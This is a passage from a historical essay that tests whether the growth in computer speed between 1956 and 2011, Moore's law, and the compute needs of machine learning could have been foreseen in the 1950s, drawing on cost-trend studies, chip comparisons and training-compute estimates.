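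However, they could not tell whether growth had accelerated smoothly or changed pace once. An exponential with a single break fitted five of the six series slightly better, even after a penalty for its extra parameters, but the differences were too small to be conclusive. They also repeated a warning from the investor Steve Jurvetson that anyone who divides a curve into segments can tell "any choice of stories" with it. They therefore estimated the position of the break from the data, and even then they declined to interpret it as a technological revolution.

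Their result is a good reason to treat 1944 as an approximate date. It does not show that growth was uneven after the war, because they would also have rejected a single exponential for the whole period if growth had been slow in the nineteenth century and steadily exponential from 1945. The more useful evidence about what could have been foreseen in 1956 is Nordhaus's finding that the cost of computing fell about as fast in the decade before 1955 as in the decade after.

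### Other estimates and the slowdown after 2005

Other researchers have found similar long-run rates. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2008 that MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years (95 percent confidence interval 5.3 to 5.9), which means it doubled every 1.7 years. They found that floating-point operations per dollar doubled every 2.3 years. In Muehlhauser and Rieber's data, MIPS per dollar grew by 14.2 factors of ten between 1940 and 2014, doubling every 1.6 years. Nordhaus's average of 45 percent a year since 1945 implies a doubling every 1.5 years.

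This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers shared data. Muehlhauser and Rieber extended a collection by Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee, who took much of theirs from Hans Moravec. Gray also used Moravec's figures, and Nagy and colleagues used Koh and Magee's. Sandberg and Bostrom worked from McCallum's list, which seems not to draw directly on Moravec. Nordhaus also used McCallum's list. Perhaps two largely separate bodies of data underlie all these estimates. If Moravec had misjudged the machines of the 1950s, several of the estimates would contain the same error.

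AI Impacts notes that Sandberg and Bostrom found slower growth in the 1970s and 1980s, followed by an acceleration to a tenfold gain every 3.5 years. An earlier version of Nordhaus's study, which relied heavily on Moravec, showed much the same pattern.

Nordhaus's series stops in 2006, five years before the Core i7-3960X. Coyle and Hampton (2023) continued it to 2022 in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, using SPEC scores and the prices of individual processors. SPEC's "speed" scores measure how quickly a computer finishes one task, and its "rate" scores measure how much work it gets through when it runs many tasks at once. Additional cores mainly improve the rate scores.

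The percentages in their study are not directly comparable with Nordhaus's, because they use base-10 logarithms. A cost that halves every year falls by 30.1 percent a year on their scale and 69.3 percent on his. Anyone who set their average of 19.5 percent for 2000 to 2005 beside his 60.8 percent for the years after 1995 would see a collapse that never happened. Multiplying their figures by 2.3 puts them on his scale:

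| SPEC score | Fall in cost, 2000–2005 (% a year) | Fall in cost, 2005–2015 (% a year) | Halving time, 2005–2015 (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers, rate | 58.6 | 25.2 | 2.8 |
| Whole numbers, speed | 25.4 | 14.4 | 4.8 |
| Floating point, rate | 59.8 | 24.0 | 2.9 |
| Floating point, speed | 35.6 | 19.2 | 3.6 |

For 2000 to 2005, the rate scores nearly match Nordhaus's 60.8 percent, although Coyle and Hampton priced processors and he priced whole computers. The speed scores show much slower progress. After 2005, the cost of computing fell about half as fast on all four measures, though for whole-number speed the change is within the margin of error.

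Coyle and Hampton nevertheless concluded in this working paper that the decline in costs had slowed since the mid-2010s "but not earlier", which is hard to reconcile with their own figures for processors. In the journal version, *21st century progress in computing* (2023), they moved the start of the slowdown to 2010. Muehlhauser and Rieber still saw an exponential trend in 2014. In their data, MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every four years from 2000 to 2014, but AI Impacts noticed that growth seemed to drop sharply in the last few years of that period.

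The Core i7-3960X has a rating 18 times that of the Pentium 4 Extreme Edition of 2003, a doubling every 1.9 years. But much of that gain came from having six cores instead of one, and a program that could use only one core became just three times as fast in those eight years. Graphics processors, which are designed to draw images by doing many calculations at once, were improving faster. Coyle and Hampton estimate that the cost of computing on them halved about every two years between 2006 and 2015.

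## What Moore's law states and how it relates to speed

The second premise of the 2013 claim is that the growth in computer speed was Moore's law. In *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 Scientific American interview, the interviewer described the law to Moore as the rule that computer power doubles each year. But doubling the number of components on a chip does not automatically double its speed.

### The cheapest number of components

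In 1965 the magazine *Electronics* asked Moore, who directed Fairchild Semiconductor's research laboratory, to forecast the next ten years of the industry. Integrated circuits then went mostly into military equipment, and many potential customers doubted that they would become cheap or reliable. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) argued that integrated circuits would become the cheapest way to make electronics, and that the cheapest circuits would have far more components.

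Moore's argument starts from the cost per component. A piece of semiconductor and its package cost about the same whether the circuit has five components or ten, so doubling a small number of components nearly halves the cost of each. But each added component can be faulty and ruin the circuit. Beyond a certain number, the manufacturer throws away so many circuits that the cost per working component rises again.

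Suppose, for illustration, that a circuit costs $1 to make and each component has a 2 percent chance of being faulty. With 10 components, 82 percent of the circuits work, and each component in a working circuit costs 12 cents. With 50 components, only 36 percent work, but the cost falls to 5.5 cents. With 200 components, fewer than 2 percent work, and the cost rises to 28 cents. The cost per component is lowest at about 50 components. If better manufacturing cuts the failure rate to 0.1 percent, the lowest cost falls to a quarter of a cent per component, at about 1,000 components.

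Faults in real components were not independent of each other, although this example assumes they were. Critics of integrated circuits made the same assumption, as Moore (2006) recalled in *Moore's Law at 40*. Only 10 to 20 percent of individual transistors worked, so by the critics' reasoning a circuit of eight transistors would work at best once in 390,000 attempts. But by 1965, according to Moore, ordinary integrated circuits had yields comparable to those of single transistors. Presumably faults came in clusters, so all the components on a good patch of silicon worked.

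In 1965, the cost per component was lowest on chips with about 50 components, and that number had roughly doubled every year. Moore saw no reason why this rate should not stay nearly constant for at least ten years. Ten more doublings would multiply the number by about a thousand, bringing it to 65,000 by 1975. He had very little data. It began with a single transistor from 1959, included a few Fairchild circuits, and ended with a device of about 60 components that was still in the laboratory. That was an increase of almost six doublings in six years.

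Moore also considered whether anyone could build such a chip. At the precision manufacturers had already reached, 65,000 components would fit in about a quarter of a square inch. He thought heat would not be a problem, because a flat chip has a cooling surface close to every component. He added that smaller structures could run faster "for the same power per unit area". This remark is the article's clearest link between the number of components and speed.

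### Why the doubling time became two years

Ten years later the forecast had come true. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore calculated what had caused the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "device and circuit cleverness", chiefly ways of wasting less of the chip's surface.

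Moore expected chips to keep growing and the lines on them to keep getting narrower, but designers were running out of wasted space to remove. His company, Intel, was developing a memory chip called a charge-coupled device (CCD), whose active parts were already about as close together as possible. Moore thought cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. Without cleverness, the number of components would have doubled 9.3 times in the 16 years since 1959, or once every 1.7 years. Moore suggested a doubling every two years, and later explained that he had rounded the contribution of cleverness up to half of the total.

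Moore expected the slower rate to begin around 1980, because Intel had denser CCD memories on the way. But alpha particles from the packaging material could wipe out several bits at once, and Intel gave up on CCD memories after its first product. The slower rate therefore began immediately. For the main type of memory chip, density doubled about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s.

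The often-quoted doubling time of 18 months did not come from Moore, who told Scientific American, "I never said 18 months." It is usually traced to David House, a colleague at Intel, who was talking about speed. House reasoned that performance would double faster than the number of components because clock rates were also rising. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan (2019) puts the actual doubling time for components over 40 years at about 24 months.

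Not all of Moore's forecasts were as accurate as his law. In 1975 he wrote that wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips, would keep growing at their past rate. A colleague pointed out that this implied wafers 57 inches across by 2000. In 2006 the industry was using wafers about 12 inches across.

Moore also misjudged other people's forecasts. At a conference in 1964, Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments predicted that in about ten years the industry would make 750 million logic gates a year, and Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predicted 250,000 gates on a single wafer. Moore thought Haggerty was perceptive and Knowles was ridiculous. Knowles turned out to be right, and Haggerty's number was far too low.

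### How more components became more speed

Most chips since the 1970s have used MOS transistors, in which the voltage on an electrode called the gate controls a current beneath it. The gate's length limits how fast the transistor can switch. According to the Computer History Museum's *Scaling of IC Process Design Rules Quantified*, Thomas Stanley of RCA pointed out in 1962 that because the gate lies flat on the chip's surface, shrinking the pattern on the chip shortens the gate and makes the transistor faster.

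Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, set out the rules that engineers now call Dennard scaling. Suppose an engineer divides every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor *k*:

- The transistor switches *k* times as fast.
- The energy per switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared. Each of these three factors falls by *k*, so the energy falls by *k*³.
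- Power is energy per switch times switches per second, so each transistor uses *k*² times less power.
- The same area holds *k*² times as many transistors, so the power per unit of area stays the same.

If *k* is 1.4, a chip of the same size has twice as many transistors, runs 1.4 times as fast and gets no hotter. Without such a rule, the heat would rise with every added transistor, so *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) calls the rule necessary but not sufficient for the law.

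Faster switching accounts for only part of the gain in speed. Designers also used the additional transistors to complete more instructions in each clock cycle. Intel's 4004 microprocessor of 1971 took eight cycles to fetch and carry out a simple instruction. A processor with a pipeline splits this work into stages and starts a new instruction while earlier ones are still in later stages. With eight stages, it can finish up to one instruction per cycle, although each instruction still takes eight cycles. The clock can also run faster if designers divide the work into more, shorter stages.

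To finish more than one instruction per cycle, a processor needs duplicate arithmetic circuits. It also needs circuits that find instructions that do not depend on each other's results, so that it can execute several at once. Caches reduce the time it spends waiting for data.

Gustavus Adolphus College's *Approximate Microprocessor Technology Trends* gives a rough formula for how these improvements combined. Every two or three years, manufacturers doubled the number of transistors. The extra transistors raised instructions per cycle by a factor of 1.4, and their smaller size let the clock run 1.4 times as fast on the same power. Since 1.4 times 1.4 is about 2, performance doubled too.

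### From the Intel 4004 to the Core i7

The two chips at either end of the period show how much each kind of improvement contributed:

| | Intel 4004 (1971) | Core i7-3960X (2011) | Growth factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock rate (million cycles per second) | 0.74 | 3,300 | 4,460 | 12.1 |
| Instructions per cycle per core | 0.124 | 8.9 | 72 | 6.2 |
| Cores | 1 | 6 | 6 | 2.6 |
| Instructions per second | 92,000 | 176 billion | 1.9 million | 20.9 |
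| Transistors | 2,300 | 2.27 billion | 990,000 | 19.9 |

The number of transistors doubled every 2.0 years, the rate Moore proposed in 1975, and speed doubled every 1.9 years. The similar rates help explain why people treat the two as one law.

The speeds are less certain than the transistor counts. The Core i7's rating is in VAX equivalents, and the 4004's is a best case. According to Elektor's *The Birth of the Microprocessor*, the 4004 needed 10.8 microseconds for a one-word instruction, or about 92,000 per second, but twice as long for a two-word instruction. *CPU DB*, a database of microprocessor history, lists the 4004 at 60,000 instructions per second, which would be right for a program in which just over half the instructions were two words long. With that figure, speed rose by a factor of 2.9 million.

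More than half of the doublings in speed came from faster clocks. Dennard scaling explains much, but not all, of the increase in clock speed. The 4004 had lines 10 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) wide, according to the Computer History Museum's *Intel's Microprocessor*, and Intel made the Core i7 with a 32-nanometre process. Taken at face value, these figures mean that dimensions shrank by a factor of about 310, so Dennard's rule predicts a clock 310 times as fast. The actual clock was 14 times as fast as predicted. Shorter pipeline stages and better types of transistor presumably supplied most of the difference.

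The Core i7's power per unit of area was also about seven times that of the 4004, though under Dennard scaling it should not have changed. The 4004 gave off 0.5 watts from 12 square millimetres. The Core i7 is rated at 130 watts, according to AnandTech's *Intel Core i7 3960X (Sandy Bridge E) Review*, and has an area of 435 square millimetres.

The near-match between the totals for transistors and speed is partly a coincidence. The two improvements that directly used the added transistors, more instructions per cycle and more cores, made the chip only about 430 times as fast. Much of the chip does no calculating. Its 15 megabytes of cache take about 755 million transistors, a third of the total, at the usual six per bit. Intel also left two of the chip's eight cores switched off because of power and yield constraints, according to HotHardware's *Intel Core i7-3960X Extreme Edition Sandy Bridge-E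 CPU*, so faulty components were still limiting how much of a chip a manufacturer could sell 46 years after Moore's article.

### The end of rising clock rates

Between 2003 and 2011, transistor counts kept growing but clock speeds barely rose. The Pentium 4 Extreme Edition of 2003 ran at 3.2 billion cycles per second, and the Core i7-3960X of 2011 ran at 3.3 billion, which is 3 percent faster.

Clock speeds stopped rising because of heat. Dennard scaling requires a lower voltage with every reduction in size, but a transistor that switches at a very low voltage leaks current even when it is off. The insulation was also becoming too thin. In the chips of the mid-2000s, the layer beneath the gate was 1.2 nanometres thick, only a couple of molecules, and electrons tunnelled through it. Voltage could therefore no longer fall in proportion to size. By Gustavus Adolphus College's estimates, each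 new generation had once cut the energy per switch by a factor of 2.8, but now cut it by only 2. Doubling the number of transistors used up that whole saving, so the clock speed could not increase.

In May 2004 Intel cancelled its latest single-core design to concentrate on chips with several cores. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* uses 5,052 SPEC results for 715 types of processor to measure the speed of programs that could use only one core. From 1996 to 2004, mainstream processors became 28 times as fast on whole-number programs, doubling in speed every 20 months. In the next eight years they became only 4.6 times as fast, gaining 21 percent a year and doubling every 3.6 years.

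These figures come from a rough trend line, drawn by eye in the article. Many manufacturers had used compilers that automatically spread work over several cores, so the article excludes the six test programs that benefited most. Including them hardly changed the conclusions. The National Research Council also found growth of more than 50 percent a year until about 2004 and slower growth afterwards.

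The remaining progress came from doing more work in each clock cycle. A Pentium G850 of 2011 scored almost four times as high as a Pentium 4 of 2004, although its clock was 9 percent slower.

At the earlier rate, a single core would have become 28 times as fast again by 2012. The shortfall is a factor of six, which happens to be the number of cores in the Core i7-3960X. A program that could use all six perfectly would have made up the loss, but few can. According to a rule that the computer designer Gene Amdahl worked out in 1967, the maximum gain is

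speed-up = 1 ÷ [*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*]

where *n* is the number of cores and *s* is the share of the work that has to be done one step after another. If *s* is 10 percent, six cores make the program four times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast.

### Growth without integrated circuits

Moore's law thus explains much of the growth between 1971 and 2004, when Dennard scaling and better designs turned more components into more speed. It cannot explain the earlier growth. The CDC 6600, built from individual transistors, was already 12.3 doublings ahead of UNIVAC I. That is nearly half the doublings between UNIVAC I and the Core i7, and about a third of those between UNIVAC I and the supercomputer Blue Gene/L.

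The 2013 commenter's remark about Moore's Law therefore conflates two facts about 1956. Integrated circuits did not exist yet, so nobody could have known a law about them. But computers were already improving fast without them, and a forecaster could have noticed that.

### Why the law held for so long

A forecaster would also have needed some reason to expect the improvement to continue. Even in hindsight, people disagree about why it did.

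One explanation is that the industry turned the forecast into a target. Moore told Scientific American that "in one respect it has become a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies know they must stay on the curve to remain competitive. The industry's trade association drew up road maps to help them do so. Moore said that once manufacturers realised a new generation of technology was arriving every three years, they moved to a two-year schedule to get ahead of one another, and components shrank faster.

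Competition from Japan meant that companies could lose the market if they fell behind. Around 1980, most American companies ran into delays with their 64-kilobit memory chips while trying ambitious new techniques. Earlier, such delays might have postponed the whole generation of chips, but Japanese companies improved their existing designs, reached the market almost two years earlier and took it over.

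Treating Moore's law as a target for the industry cannot explain the first decade. Moore wrote that the industry did not explicitly analyse the pace in the beginning. A target also cannot overcome physical limits. Clock speeds stalled after 2004, even though customers would gladly have bought chips with faster clocks.

Moore thought his law was "really about economics". Finished silicon sold for around a billion dollars an acre throughout his career. Because this price hardly changed, a company that fit twice as many transistors into the same area halved the cost of each, and companies that failed to do so lost their customers. Chip sales also had to pay for the next factory, and the cost of a factory doubled about every four years, so the law could continue only while the market for chips kept expanding.

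This explains why companies tried so hard, but not why they succeeded. A car that ran 1,600 miles on a gallon of petrol would also sell well, but nobody has made one. Computers differ from cars because they consist of huge numbers of nearly identical parts that only have to switch on and off. Such parts can still work when they are made much smaller, and for several decades shrinking them made them work better.

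Another explanation, from Ray Kurzweil, is that companies switch to a new technology when the old one approaches its limits. He traces the growth of computing through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. This explanation at least covers the years before 1965, and it would have given someone in 1956 a reason for optimism, since transistors were then replacing tubes. But changing technologies does not guarantee fast growth. By Nordhaus's figures, a century of new calculating machines before 1945 brought only slow progress. The later changes brought faster growth because electronic switches could become much smaller and faster.

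Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, tried to test the robustness of Moore's law without settling its cause. They asked whether the trend would still have held if history had gone slightly differently. They found it hard to think of a reliable way to break the trend as long as technological civilisation survived. The main exception was the loss of the free market, and they noted that Soviet computers fell far behind Western ones.

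The test is weaker than it seems, because it is hard to imagine how a trend might break without knowing its cause. Dennard scaling suggests one obvious way. If leakage had become severe at one micron instead of at a few dozen nanometres, clock rates would have stalled decades earlier. The failure of CCD memories was a real break of this kind. It brought forward the change from one-year to two-year doubling by about five years. By Moore's own projection, chips would otherwise have had nearly six times as many components. Growth remained exponential, but at a rate that nobody had predicted for those years.

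## How faster hardware made large-scale machine learning possible

The third premise of the 2013 claim is that artificial intelligence needed the growth in computer speed. The commenter inferred this from an estimate of the brain's computing power. A more direct test is to count the arithmetic that working systems required.

Most of these systems use machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. The most successful kind is the neural network, which consists of many simple units that each multiply their inputs by adjustable weights and add up the results. During training, the computer runs examples through the network, measures the error and changes the weights slightly to reduce it.

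### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, from a research institute that tracks the field, describes two ways to estimate it. One is to count the operations:

training compute = multiply-adds per example × 2 × 3 × examples × passes through the examples

The 2 is there because each multiply-add is two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The 3 is there because training involves producing the network's answer and then working out how each weight contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much work. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* applies this calculation to ResNet, an image-recognition network from 2015. ResNet needed 11.4 billion multiply-adds per image and went through 1.2 million images 128 times, which comes to about 10¹⁹ operations.

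The other way to estimate the operations used in training is to multiply together the number of chips, the training time, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed the program achieves. Epoch AI puts that share at 30 to 50 percent for large training runs. In its example, OpenAI trained ImageGPT for the equivalent of 2,500 days on one graphics chip with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second. At 30 percent of that peak, the training took 8.1 × 10²¹ operations.

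### AlexNet on an IBM 704

People were already simulating neural networks in 1956. Nathaniel Rochester, one of the Dartmouth organisers, used a 704 to test a theory by Donald Hebb and Peter Milner about how groups of neurons come to work together. In *Tests on a cell assembly theory of the action of the brain*, Rochester and colleagues (1956) reported that such groups formed in an unorganised network but did not yet behave quite as the theory required. A year later Frank Rosenblatt's group at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory began simulating the perceptron, a simple network that learns to recognise visual patterns, also on a 704 (Rosenblatt, *Perceptron Simulation Experiments*, 1960).

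Epoch AI estimates that training the 1960 perceptron took 720 million operations. On the IBM 704, a floating-point addition took 84 microseconds and a multiplication took 204. A program that alternated between the two would have done about 6,900 operations per second, so training the perceptron would have taken about 29 hours.

AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto in 2012, sorts photographs into a thousand categories. It won that year's main image-recognition contest, which persuaded much of the field to switch to large neural networks. Training it took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, about 650 million times as many as training the perceptron.

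Training AlexNet on a single IBM 704 would have taken 2.1 million years and cost about $790 billion in rent. All 123 machines that customers rented or bought would have needed 17,000 years working together. These estimates are too low because they count only the arithmetic. AlexNet has about 60 million weights, enough to fill the 704's largest core memory 1,800 times, so the machine would also have spent centuries reading them from tape.

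A Core i7-3960X could have trained AlexNet in one to two months. A single instruction can act on eight numbers at once, so each core can do eight additions and eight multiplications per cycle. With six cores at 3.3 billion cycles per second, the peak is 317 billion operations per second. Training would take 57 days at 30 percent of this peak and 34 days at 50 percent.

The same assumptions, with the Intel chip at 30 percent of its peak, give the times for other systems:

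| System | Year | Training compute (operations) | Time on an IBM 704 | Time on a Core i7-3960X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 1960 | 7.2 × 10⁸ | 29 hours | 0.008 seconds |
| LeNet-5 (reads handwritten digits) | 1998 | 2.8 × 10¹² | 13 years | 29 seconds |
| AlexNet | 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 2.1 million years | 57 days |
| GPT-3 (language model) | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1.4 trillion years | 100,000 years |
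| Grok 4 (language model) | 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 2,300 trillion years | 170 million years |

For this kind of arithmetic, the Intel chip is 14 million times as fast as the 704 when the Intel chip runs at 30 percent of its peak speed, and 46 million times as fast when it runs at its peak. The 2013 commenter's factor of 44 million was too high for ordinary programs, but by luck it is in the right range for neural networks.

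The 123 machines together could have trained LeNet-5 in about five weeks if the work could have been divided perfectly. No laboratory would have received that much machine time, but a forecaster in 1956 could have expected a machine that reads digits by assuming only a modest improvement in hardware.

Even if a clever programmer had worked out the weights without training, a 704 would have been far too slow to use them. Based on AlexNet's training, which made 90 passes through 1.2 million photographs, recognising one photograph takes about 1.5 billion operations, or two and a half days on a 704.

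The estimates for individual models can be far off. Epoch AI labels its figures as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30. When a company discloses too little about a language model, Epoch AI may infer the training compute from test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tried on models whose training compute was known. OpenAI's analysis put AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, at 300,000 times AlexNet's training compute, but Epoch AI's current list puts it at about 1,400 times. The two may differ in how they count the games the program played against itself. An error of that size amounts to about eight doublings, out of the 30 between AlexNet and Grok 4.

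Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, is probably no longer the largest. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, but this is a guess.

### Faster chips, then more of them

Training compute grew by a factor of 650 million in the 52 years from the perceptron to AlexNet, and by a factor of 1.1 billion in the next 13 years, from AlexNet to Grok 4. Unlike the first increase, which needed little more than better computers, the second required a great deal of money.

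Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, fitted trends to about 120 milestone systems. Between 1952 and 2010, training compute doubled every 21 months, with a confidence interval of 17 to 29 months. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 19 systems. But it is close to the rate at which price-performance improved over the same decades, so a laboratory with a constant budget could have kept up by replacing its computers. From 2010 to 2022, training compute doubled about every six months.

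Part of the acceleration came from graphics processors, which suit neural networks because most of the multiplications and additions can run in parallel. Researchers at Stanford were already training networks on graphics processors in 2009. Training AlexNet on two graphics cards took five to six days, roughly a tenth of the time needed by a Core i7-3960X running at 30 percent of its peak. Google later designed chips specifically for neural networks, called tensor processing units, and used some in AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

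Developers also used more chips. A Google network of 2016 took 800 graphics processors to train, Meta's Llama 3.1 took 16,384 in 2024, and Grok 4 took 200,000. For the ten largest models at any time since 2018, Epoch AI estimates that hardware speed grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and the training time by 1.53. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for a little over a quarter of the growth in training computation, longer training for a third and additional chips for the remaining 40 percent.

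More chips and longer training cost money, so the growth in training compute can also be split into growth in spending and growth in performance per dollar. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of leading language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and training costs by a factor of 3.5. The performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. The two smaller factors multiply to 5.2, so they account for roughly all of the growth in compute, with spending contributing about three quarters of it on a logarithmic scale.

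A growth factor of 1.49 a year means a doubling every 21 months, the same rate at which training compute grew before 2010. Hardware has kept improving at about its old pace, and rapidly growing budgets have increased training compute further. If training compute had kept doubling every 21 months after AlexNet, the largest model of mid-2025 would have used about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is more than OpenAI's language model GPT-1 used in 2018, but less than Google's BERT-Large used later that year.

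Companies that train large models now spend sums that no university could match. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that money pays for running models for customers rather than training them.

The growth in computing performance up to 2011 made AlexNet affordable for three people at a university. It only partly explains models on the scale of Grok 4, which also required companies willing to pay for hundreds of thousands of chips. But money could not have replaced the earlier progress, since even a million IBM 704s would have taken more than two years to train AlexNet.

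### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

The size of a system does not prove that the size was necessary. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, tried to measure how much computing power contributed in five areas. For each, they collected records of how well programs had performed and how much computing power they had used. They then fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power:

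| Area | Observations | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 for each | error smaller by about 0.3 °F | 73–94% |
| Protein structure | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration by BP | 33 | success rate higher by 43 percentage points | 85% |

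Elo is a rating system for players. A program rated 242 points above its opponent can expect to score about 80 percent.

In every area, steady progress required exponentially growing computing power. The US weather agency's three-day forecasts were off by an average of 5.8 degrees Fahrenheit in 1972 and 3.0 degrees in 2017. At the growth rate Thompson and colleagues estimate, the agency's computing power grew by a factor of about 100 million in those 45 years. If computing power had grown only linearly, most of that gain in accuracy would not have happened.

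The percentages in the last column measure how closely performance followed computing power. They don't show what share of the progress computing power caused, although Thompson and colleagues come close to reading them that way. Algorithms improved over the same years. If algorithms and computing power had both improved steadily and contributed equally, a graph of performance against computing power alone would still have shown an almost perfect fit. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge in passing that their result implicitly includes the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra power.

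They reasonably argue that the effect is still real, because engineers in these fields test it directly. The weather agency, for example, runs a forecast for twice the permitted time to see whether a computer twice as fast would improve it. When IBM's team planned the hardware for Deep Blue, the machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, they expected about 200 Elo points from every tenfold increase in speed. That isn't far below 242, so most of the gain in chess probably did come from hardware.

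The data are thin in places. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers on protein structure and found usable figures for computing power in five. In oil exploration they dropped three of the four companies, two for lack of data and one because its records looked implausible. They also removed the time trend from BP's results, so the 85 percent applies only to the variation that remained. Their figures for Go begin in 1990. Some of their totals are also inconsistent. They say computing power for chess grew by a factor of 100 million in one passage and by a factor of 140 in another. Only the larger figure fits their growth rate of 38 percent a year over the 62 years from Bernstein's program on the 704 to 2019.

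### Algorithms and data

Chess is also one of the best arguments that algorithms matter. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second on 480 specialised processors. Thompson and colleagues cite a later experiment indicating that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 personal computer. Personal computers were therefore fast enough to beat Kasparov before Deep Blue did, but no one had yet written a good enough program.

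Something similar happened with neural networks. Between the perceptron of 1960 and the end of 1986, no model with an Epoch AI estimate used more training compute than the perceptron. Yet the Cray-1 of 1975 was about 4,000 times as fast as a 704, and although few researchers could use a Cray-1, even a VAX was at least ten times as fast as a 704. The lack of a good way to train networks with several layers held the field back. In 1986 researchers in San Diego and Pittsburgh published influential work on back-propagation, which calculates how each weight in such a network should change. Three years later, a network that read handwritten postcodes used 2,000 times as much compute as their experiments.

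Computing power on AlexNet's scale was available before 2012. SB-LM, a language model from 2007, used 1,500 processors and three times AlexNet's training compute. It counted how often sequences of words occurred in a huge collection of text, whereas AlexNet was a neural network.

Large-scale machine learning also required large datasets. AlexNet was trained on 1.2 million hand-labelled photographs. Faster processors could not do the labelling, although cheap chips helped fill the internet with digital photographs.

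More computing power does not guarantee a better model even today. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and some people suspect that it lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements. But companies find such improvements by running many experiments, which also need a great deal of computing power, so the effects of hardware and algorithms are hard to separate.

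OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* (2020) found that, within about seven years of AlexNet, better algorithms had cut the number of operations needed to train a network to the same accuracy by a factor of 44. Over the same period, Moore's law would have cut the cost of a fixed amount of computing by a factor of 11, so algorithms contributed more than chips did. Over the longer period since 1956, hardware contributed more. Even with the improved algorithms and the photographs, a programmer in 1956 would have had to run a 704 for 49,000 years to train the network.

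## What engineers of the 1950s expected of future computers

The fourth premise of the 2013 claim is that nothing known in 1956 supported expecting fast growth. What engineers wrote about future machines shows what informed people believed, and some of it was also evidence that faster machines were coming. When a company had signed a contract for a much faster computer and already had some of the parts in its laboratory, outsiders had a reason to expect one. The strongest prediction to look for is one of a sustained rate of growth, not just of faster machines or a single large step.

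### John von Neumann, 1949 to 1955

John von Neumann, a mathematician at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, helped to create the modern computer. In 1949 he contributed a one-page article, "The Future of High-Speed Computing", to the proceedings of an IBM seminar (reprinted in Ptak (2011), *History of the Future*). Some people worried at the time that very fast machines would run out of work, because planning and coding a problem would take far longer than solving it. Von Neumann replied that people had always chosen problems to suit their machines. With faster machines they would move on to larger problems, until solving a problem again took longer than programming it. He expected a year or two of inefficient use while people looked for suitable problems, and he already had some in mind, such as turbulence in three dimensions and the quantum mechanics of several particles.

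Von Neumann predicted faster machines, writing of "the extremely high speeds which may now be hoped for", but did not say how fast they would be. His argument is still useful to a forecaster because it gives a reason to expect demand for speed to continue, though it does not establish whether engineers could meet that demand.

Von Neumann returned to the subject in December 1954, when IBM handed over the Naval Ordnance Research Calculator (NORC) to the US Navy. Ubell (1954), in *New Computer May Yield 60-Day Weather Forcasts*, reported that NORC was ten times as fast as any other computer. At the ceremony, von Neumann (1954), in *Dr. John von Neumann at the dedication of the NORD* (the title misspells the machine's name), estimated that NORC could calculate a simple 24-hour forecast for the United States in about half a minute, and a 30- to 60-day forecast for a whole hemisphere in about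 a day.

He ended by saying that in 99 cases out of 100, people planning a new computer should consider demand and price, but in the hundredth they should simply specify the most powerful machine that the state of the art allows, as the Navy had done. He hoped that someone would do this again "very soon". The factor of ten described a machine that already existed, and he gave no such figure for its successor.

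Von Neumann's best-known statement about the future was about technology in general. His essay for *Fortune* magazine, *Can we survive technology?* (von Neumann, 1955), discussed the dangers of rapid technical change. In a passage quoted in *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology*, he traced the crisis to the speed of progress and "the probable further acceleration thereof". So one of the leading computer designers of the time expected technological progress to speed up, but nobody could have worked out the speed of a future computer from his statement.

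### A hundred times as fast

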